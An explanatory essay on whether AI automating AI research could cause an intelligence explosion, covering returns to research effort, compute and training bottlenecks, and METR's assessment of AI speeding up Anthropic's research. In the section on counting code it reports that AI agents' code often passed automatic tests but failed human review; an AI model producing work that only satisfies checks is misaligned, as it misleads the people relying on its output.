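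With a fixed number of chips, *k* is constant and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{p-1}$. If *p* is below 1, the growth rate falls because the growing workforce doesn't fully offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If *p* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, the growing workforce more than offsets the difficulty, and each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before.

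For example, suppose that software quality is growing threefold a year when automation begins. That corresponds to a growth rate of 1.1, since $e^{1.1}$ is about 3. From then on the growth rate is

$$g(t) = \frac{1.1}{1-1.1\,(p-1)\,t}$$

with *t* in years. If *p* is 1.4, the bottom of the fraction is 1 − 0.44*t*. It falls to a tenth after about 2.0 years, by which time growth is ten times as fast as at the start. It reaches zero after 2.3 years, when the formula gives infinite growth and the model breaks down. If *p* is 0.8, the bottom is 1 + 0.22*t*, and the growth rate halves in about 4.5 years.

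| Time since automation | Quality if *p* = 0.8 | Quality if *p* = 1 | Quality if *p* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 2 years | 6.2 | 9.0 | 200 |

At six months, the three paths are so close that rough measurements couldn't distinguish them. At two years, software on the fastest path is more than thirty times as good as on the slowest. A company might not know which path it was on until it had little time left to respond.

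The original papers use the letter *r* in two ways. Ord uses it for the power called *p* here, while most other researchers use it for the ratio λ/β, which is the returns to research effort. The two numbers usually differ. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the power is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.4. But both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either one can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. From here on, *r* means the ratio.

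### How large are the returns to research effort?

If the ratio *r* is 1.5, then doubling all the research ever done on a technology doubles its quality one and a half times, making it about 2.8 times as good. In principle, anyone with a record of past effort and results can estimate *r*.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error). They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year, and results by existing estimates of how quickly each field had cut the computing power it needed. They then used Bayesian statistics to find which values of λ and β fitted both. Their central estimates of *r* lay between 1.2 and 1.9, all high enough for progress to accelerate.

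The uncertainty is large, however. The 90 percent intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so only the last lies entirely above 1. Paper counts are also a crude measure of effort. A count of language papers misses the computer vision research that contributed much to "residual connections", a way of passing information between layers that modern language models use. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

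Ho and Whitfill tried a second method for language models, measuring research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of by papers. On the scale where 1.1 means threefold growth a year, OpenAI's spending on computing grew at 1.3 and its staff at 0.85. Computing made up about two thirds of the cost of research, so total research effort grew at about 1.15. Training efficiency grew at about 1.1. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in effort gives an *r* of 0.96, just below the threshold of 1, although this method leaves out research done elsewhere, such as in universities. They also calculated that if a shortage of chips for experiments holds research back to a plausible degree, all their estimates should fall to about a third of their original values, putting them all below 1.

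So the estimates don't settle whether an explosion would happen. Ho and Whitfill think better statistics on old data will help less than experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each discovers.

Chan and colleagues nevertheless worked out what the paper-based estimates would imply for a company that had fully automated its research. Their paper carries weight partly because of who signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and they started from a recent estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. With these numbers, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and nine doublings take

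$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.76 + 0.76^2 + \dots + 0.76^8) \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. The earlier example with *p* = 1.4 needed two years to speed up tenfold because it started from threefold growth a year, whereas doubling every 4.5 months means more than sixfold growth a year.

The 17-month estimate is much less certain than it looks. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would still be about 1.4, but the same acceleration would take roughly twice as long. The smaller values may well be more accurate. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill regard as unrealistic. However,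 the calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers start work.

Chan and colleagues give reasons why estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. The data come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some software advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, pay off mainly at large scale. Returns could therefore be lower with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and they count a smarter AI as a certain number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, these estimates understate the value of making AI smarter.

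All these estimates of *r* are for research done without people. Cunningham and colleagues studied today's partial automation, measuring AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculated that the acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point gain on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimated that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents came out.

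### How long does a generation take?

When *p* is above 1, the growth equation has a vertical asymptote, meaning that *A* passes every finite level before a certain date. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. He objects to the usual equation because it makes an asymptote look like the natural result of any growth faster than exponential, although such growth can occur without one.

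Part of the problem is the choice of a power of *A*. Suppose instead that *A* rises at the speed *A* log *A*. The solution is

$$A(t) = A_0^{\,e^{t}}$$

which eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. This might happen if each AI researcher's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of how many of them there are, because they learn a little from each other. Ord admits that this is a narrow case, and that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily prevent it.

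Ord's other, more important argument is that the growth equation treats progress as continuous, as though an AI could use each tiny improvement the instant it found it. In practice, a company must design, train and test a new system before that system can help build its successor. The time this takes is called the generation time, and Ord proves that there can be no asymptote unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

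Suppose every generation takes six months, and each system's ability is the square of the last one's. Starting from 2, ability rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after two years. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential. But ability never becomes infinite, because the company completes only two generations a year and each adds a finite amount.

Now suppose that the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time in months is

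$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 12$$

The company would get through infinitely many generations within a year, so even if each added only a single point of ability, ability would pass every finite level in that time. This requires the generation time to shrink quickly enough. If the nth generation took six months divided by n, the generations would take 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on. The total time would then grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote.

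The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. He imagined AI researchers who take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. In practice, chip factories need time to retool and companies need time to train models. Ord therefore expects that growth would accelerate while generation times fell, settle into a very fast exponential once they could fall no further, and level off as AI approached some limit.

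This objection rules out the asymptote, but most of the danger remains. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, it would still produce a decade of progress every year. The generation time also provides a practical check on forecasts. At the end of the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculated, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. If training still took three months, each new model would need software about a hundred times as good as its predecessor's to keep up that pace.

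Companies might get round this by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining. They could also use efficiency gains to shorten their training runs. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, raised this second possibility in its 2025 paper *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* No one yet knows how much either method could help.

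Observers couldn't tell from rising growth rates alone that an asymptote was approaching. If AI's ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would follow a curve of about $e^{0.05t^2}$, with *t* in months, which grows faster than an exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the loop was getting shorter.

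### Cheaper AI and smarter AI

Adding AI labour to Jones's equation involved treating better software as more workers. This makes the mathematics easy but leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". Ho and Whitfill write that infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would arguably have little effect on the world.

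*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates AI progress into capability and efficiency. In its model, AI research consists of many tasks, and too little work on any one of them holds back the research as a whole. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Getting better at a task AI can already do therefore counts as efficiency, although most people would call it getting smarter.

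Progress in efficiency alone isn't enough, because some tasks still need people. If people must do a tenth of the work and nothing can replace it, research can go at most ten times as fast as before, however efficient AI becomes, because the staff can do no more than concentrate on that tenth. Tadepalli allows for some substitution between tasks, which raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Progress in capability alone isn't enough either, because as AI takes on more of the tasks, the company must spread the same number of chips more thinly. An explosion needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough, though it doesn't require AI ever to take over the last task.

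Each kind of progress has its own returns to research effort, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli divided the annual growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86, to get returns of 1.07. To measure capability, he used METR's time horizons. From the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimated that AI takes over about 60 percent of the remaining human work each time its time horizon doubles. After removing the part of that progress due to bigger training runs, he estimated returns of 3.45.

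Both numbers pass the test, but efficiency only barely does. Tadepalli reran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the runs, and in another 37 percent only capability improved fast enough. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

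If he is right, the most useful thing AI companies could publish is how quickly they are cutting the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance. But the high figure for capability assumes that the length of a task is a good guide to whether AI can do it, and that METR's 96 tasks are a fair sample of AI research. That seems easy to doubt, since choosing a research direction may be hard for AI for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes a person. In that case, capability could hold back the loop after all.

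### How large and how quick would an explosion be?

An intelligence explosion could end after a small gain, so knowing that progress would accelerate isn't enough to date superintelligence. In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the explosion's size. They imagined a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its supply of chips stays fixed. The outcome then depends mainly on the initial speedup in research, the returns to research effort, and how much room software has to improve.

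To estimate the initial jump in the speed of software progress, Davidson and Houlden considered surveys of AI researchers and a simple formula. In the formula, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. They chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because less capable AI might already have made some of the easier gains by then.

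Their median for *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They began with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it, because efficient training also produces smarter AI. Adding improvements made after pretraining brought it to about 4. They then lowered it to 3 because the company would have no extra computing power for experiments, to 1.7 because researchers couldn't exploit ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen over time. Each adjustment is reasonable, but the sizes of most of them are guesses. Without the doubling for smarter AI, the final figure would be below 1.

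The room for improvement is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden compared the computing needed to train such an AI with the computing a human brain does during a lifetime of learning, then considered how much better a learning system could be than a brain. They concluded that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits. In their model, *r* falls steadily as software approaches those limits, so any explosion eventually slows down.

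They ran the model many times with different values and got these rounded probabilities:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | 60% | 40% |
| At least ten years' worth | 20% | 10% |

A year's worth means a year of AI progress at recent rates, from better software and more chips together. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of that progress, so software alone must make six years of its usual progress to produce three years' worth. With the median initial jump, software improves eight times as fast as before, which already amounts to four years' worth of progress in a year without further acceleration. This is why the 60 percent is less fragile than the estimate of *r*. Reaching ten years' worth usually requires high returns that last a long time.

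The scenario in *AI 2027* is faster than most of these simulations. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that it fits about ten years of progress into 13 months, and their model gives about a 20 percent chance of something faster. They think 30 years of progress in one year would take a major new approach to AI. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers. Their model also assumes the number of chips stays fixed, which is conservative because companies would probably keep buying more.

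They estimate that an AI that met the AI Futures Project's numerical standard for superintelligence, but only in AI research, would be about six years of progress beyond their starting point. On their model, the chance of making that much progress within a year is therefore between 20 and 60 percent. Superintelligence in other fields could take longer.

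## What could slow or stop an intelligence explosion?

The growth equation allows for ideas getting harder to find, but it leaves out everything research needs besides researchers. A company with millions of AI researchers would still need computing power to run their experiments, and data and time to train each new model. It might also have to wait for people to do the work AI still couldn't do.

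### Computing power for experiments

Researchers can't tell in advance which changes to a training method will help, so they have to test them, and that takes chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for 23 and 12 percent of this kind of spending.

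If the number of chips stays fixed, how far AI researchers can speed up progress depends on how well extra thinking makes up for a lack of experiments. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function:

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *F* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour, all equal to 1 today. If ρ is above zero, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can help, just as a bakery with one oven gains little from a hundredth baker. In that case, if *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, the second term shrinks towards zero and *F* can never exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which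 is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

| ρ | Elasticity | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 or more | 1 or more | No limit |

Most estimates from other industries count against an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, and a study of American manufacturing found about −0.4. If AI research resembled manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make software progress only six times as fast, and progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

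Forethought doubts that the industrial estimates apply to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. With so much labour, a company could plan its experiments better, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and make all its code more efficient. Forethought therefore finds a limit below ten times today's pace implausible, and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

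In Forethought's range, a thousandfold increase in research labour would make progress 10 to 32 times as fast, and a 100,000-fold increase would make it 20 to 320 times as fast. A shortage of chips would therefore matter much more late in an explosion than at its start. But the range rests mainly on Forethought's judgement and conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, and nobody has been able to test this.

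### Must experiments grow with the models?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute computing for labour in their research. If substitution is easy, a company should buy much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to salaries. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, the paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. On this estimate, a lack of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

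The second version changes one assumption. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, because small tests may not reveal what works in a large model. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. Under this assumption, the elasticity fell to about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

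More efficient software wouldn't solve this problem. It lets a company do more with the chips it uses for experiments, but it also raises the effective size of the largest training run by the same factor, so the company can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. With an elasticity below 1 and a fixed number of chips, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

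Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research computing at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research outside final training runs as on the runs themselves. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both could be wrong. This is especially true of the second, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

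Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. Forethought argues that software progress should have slowed if these experiments were essential, but it did not.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests instead that progress stayed fast because some ideas help mainly at large scale. In one study, modern transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design for language models, in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations. In a run thirty times as large, they were 26 times as efficient. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> calculations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from the transformer and one later change in the balance between model size and training data. The experiments stopped five orders of magnitude short of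 that size, so the exact figure is unreliable. But if the pattern holds, companies got much of their "software" progress by applying a few old ideas on ever larger machines, and AI researchers with a fixed number of chips couldn't repeat that progress.

The University of Chicago team led by Josephson similarly concluded that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. An explosion could still happen, because leading companies already have enormous machines, and a new idea that works best at large scale could bring a large gain without new chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that such ideas can support either side of the argument. Ho also points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training runs, which he attributes mainly to better data.

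The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Ho thinks chips will probably hold back an explosion, but he gives about a 15 percent chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a year. That would be five years of progress at the recent rate, which he estimates at tenfold a year. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of roughly the same outcome.

Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiments could help settle the matter. Besides random computing budgets, they suggested testing how many ideas that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If most do, AI researchers could learn a lot from small runs. But a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model, so only a handful of companies could run one.

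### Work that stays at human speed

People may still have to do part of the research. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole job goes

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/s}$$

times as fast. AI that works ten times as fast speeds up the whole job 5.3 times, and AI that works a hundred times as fast speeds it up 9.2 times, close to the tenfold limit. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this "weak link" reasoning to economic growth. As Tadepalli explains, this is why they emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

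The limit is higher if extra work on one task can partly make up for too little work on another. A company short of people to choose its experiments might run more of them and choose less carefully. Tadepalli uses an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, which he took from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. With unlimited AI labour, his formula gives these limits on research capacity, compared with what the human staff could do alone:

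| Share of tasks only people can do | Limit with no substitution | Limit with an elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

Even modest substitution makes the last tenth of the work a much weaker constraint. However, the 0.61 figure comes from models of the wider economy, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI research tasks.

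The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled research in several sectors that help one another, with higher output paying for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors made growth infinite within six years, at which point the equations break down. They found that this can happen even while there are tasks AI can't yet do, if automation advances fast enough.

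That counters the claim that an explosion is impossible while any human work remains. It doesn't show whether automation will be fast enough, and Chan and colleagues say they lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Six years would be a slow take-off if AGI arrived when software research became fully automated.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that people might remain necessary because AI research is messy work that depends on looking through data, developing intuitions and sometimes gambling on a large training run. His team once found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert doubts that AI trained to raise narrow scores would make such discoveries. But Chan and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI sometimes predicts better than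 human experts which research ideas will work, so this kind of intuition may not require people for long.

Partial automation could also produce a burst of progress that runs out. Cunningham and colleagues imagine two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, only one of which AI can improve. Even if AI cuts that one's use to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's potential, better code can at most double the model's speed. Growth could look self-sustaining during such a burst, until the easy improvements had been made.

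### Time to train

Each generation of AI needs a training run, which now takes months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively concludes that these runs would delay an explosion without stopping it.

Training time may not prevent an intelligence explosion, mainly because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose its software becomes four times as efficient between one model and the next. It could use a factor of two to make the next model better and the other factor of two to train it in half the time. If it kept this up, its training runs would last 100 days, then 50, then 25, and so on, and would total less than 200 days. The company would have to find each fourfold improvement faster than the last, but the idea of an intelligence explosion already assumes that it can.

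Retraining could still slow an explosion enough to matter. In Forethought's spreadsheet simulation, an explosion took about three times as long with retraining as without it if the first training run lasted 100 days, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions were very extreme. With a 30-day first run, it took about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. Forethought found shorter delays in its theoretical analysis because it assumed that companies would already have cut their training times before the explosion began.

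The AI Futures Project made a similar change to its model in August 2026. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model now simulates the leading company's training run, so a software improvement has to go through training before it takes effect. This made very fast take-offs less likely in the model.

Experiments also take time, and researchers have to solve some problems in order. A thousand AIs can test a thousand ideas at once, but they can't start on a question that depends on the results until they have them. Chan and colleagues warn that the usual growth equations leave out these delays, and so imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress instantly. They know of no direct evidence on how much the delays would matter.

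### Data and slow feedback

Language models learned mostly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People can write new examples, but they may struggle to write useful ones for an AI that is better than they are.

Companies have partly escaped this problem in mathematics and coding. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the results. This method also suits much of AI research. But in biology, an AI might design a drug in an afternoon, and testing whether it helps patients would then take years.

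It is hard to say whether data would slow the research loop itself. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that much of the progress usually credited to better algorithms came from better data. One way to get better data, called distillation, is to train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training computation. But distillation needs a better model to copy, so it does little for a company that already has the best one. AI could help more by building new practice tasks with automatic checks. Ho thinks this might be enough for an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't know how far it could go.

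Forethought is sceptical that a shortage of data would stop an intelligence explosion. One objection it considered is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. That may be true of today's algorithms. But people learn most jobs from far fewer examples, so a better algorithm should be able to as well, and finding one is the kind of problem AI researchers would work on.

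A lack of feedback seems more likely to make an explosion uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve AI, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the loop to continue. A company could therefore have AI that is superhuman at mathematics, programming and AI research but is not superintelligent.

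### Chips, money and energy

It is reasonable to assume a fixed number of chips over a few months, but not over several years, because companies could buy more and better ones. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself. It gives better chip technology about 65 percent and the production of more chips about 80 percent. The software loop is the quickest of the three. Producing more chips requires factories and power plants, but it doesn't depend on a constant supply of new ideas.

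These loops can also sustain acceleration together when each would die out alone. Cunningham and colleagues, building on the work of Davidson and colleagues, show that this happens if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, too weak to sustain itself. If extra revenue pays for enough chips and data to add another 0.4, the total is 1.1 and progress keeps accelerating. This doesn't require the whole economy to grow first, because an AI company can reinvest its own revenue.

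GATE includes this wider loop, in which investment buys chips, the chips train and run AI, the AI takes over tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Weak links limit the economy as they do research. With an elasticity of 0.61, automating half of all tasks would raise the output of labour at most sixfold, even if AI labour were free and unlimited. Cunningham and colleagues also list power, capital and slow growth in the wider economy as possible constraints on the supply of computing.

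Of these obstacles, only a strict need for ever more experiments at the largest scale could stop a software explosion outright. Even then, progress could accelerate again as companies built more chips, though over years instead of months. Work that still needs people would limit the speed of progress for as long as AI couldn't do it. Training time would mostly cause delay, and slow feedback would hold back some fields more than others.

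A take-off can still be fast even if there is a limit on its speed. Davidson and Houlden's figure of six years of progress to reach superintelligence in AI research equals twelve years of software progress at its usual pace if no new chips arrive. If software progress can speed up at most sixfold, the limit from manufacturing, those twelve years of progress would take at least two years. If it can speed up 32-fold, the low end of Forethought's range, they could take as little as four and a half months, although training time and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would probably make it longer.

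## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies publish impressive figures about how much AI helps them, but some measure the share of the work that AI does, some how much faster people work with it, and some how much faster AI itself improves. An intelligence explosion depends on how fast AI improves, and that pace could stay almost the same even as AI takes over most of the work.

Suppose AI writes 80 percent of a company's code, and its researchers used to spend 40 percent of their time coding. If the AI's part of the coding now takes no time, a project that took 100 hours takes 68, so the researchers work about 1.5 times as fast. But they also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. With the same chips, software progress speeds up only by the square root of the labour speed-up, or about 1.2 times.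 Companies also improve AI by training it with more computing power. If software normally provides half of the progress, AI as a whole improves about 1.1 times as fast as before.

In general, if researchers work *u* times as fast, this model speeds up AI progress by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{u}}{2}$$

| Speed of researchers | Speed of software progress | Speed of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
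| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at a company, it must have sped up the researchers' work by far more. Cotra estimates that their work must be four to nine times faster at the start. She thinks this must then rise to perhaps ten times to keep up that pace, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner while the company hires no faster.

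Saying that AI makes staff ten times as fast is also a stronger claim than saying it is equivalent to having ten times as many staff, because a larger team has to divide the work and keep each other informed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, sets a strict test for such claims. A fourfold speed-up means that the company would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding.

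### How much of the work does AI do?

At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues collected. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The supervision figure is more informative, because AI can write a lot of code while a programmer still checks every step. Even so, if people spent no time on that 26 percent and did everything else at their old pace, they would work only about 1.35 times as fast.

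Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic models this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. The argument holds only if each line is as useful and concise as one written before 2025, which is easy to doubt when a machine can produce lines at almost no cost.

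METR has found other reasons to be careful about counting code. METR (2025) gave an AI agent a few real software tasks, and the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Agents have improved since, but in March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

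### How much faster do people work?

METR ran the best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers in early 2025, randomly deciding whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. That result is now out of date, because the models were much weaker than today's. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described new data suggesting that more recent tools do speed developers up. The estimated speed-ups were 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low because the programmers who expected most from AI were less willing to take part.

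That leaves researchers relying on self-reports. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks that weren't worth doing before. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR suspects that all these answers are too high, and the 2025 trial supports that suspicion.

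Anthropic's employees make larger claims. Cotra mentions informal reports of about a 12-fold speed-up from internal models, close to the 10-fold speed-up she calculated. Neither number is firm, so I don't give the match much weight.

10 depends on a guess about how labour and experiments combine, and 12 depends on people's impressions. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were crude and people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

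### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To find out whether AI itself was improving faster, METR needed data from inside a company, and Anthropic agreed to provide it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

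The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's best score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores or tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

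From the evidence it saw, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani (2026) add in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR's staff disagreed on some points, but that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup.

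METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without its help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6, close to the 1.7 that moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration in late 2025. As METR understands it, AI also can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

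Outsiders cannot check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, the claim that matters most for take-off. Full publication might not settle that claim either, because METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

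Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was more modest than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up the work, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

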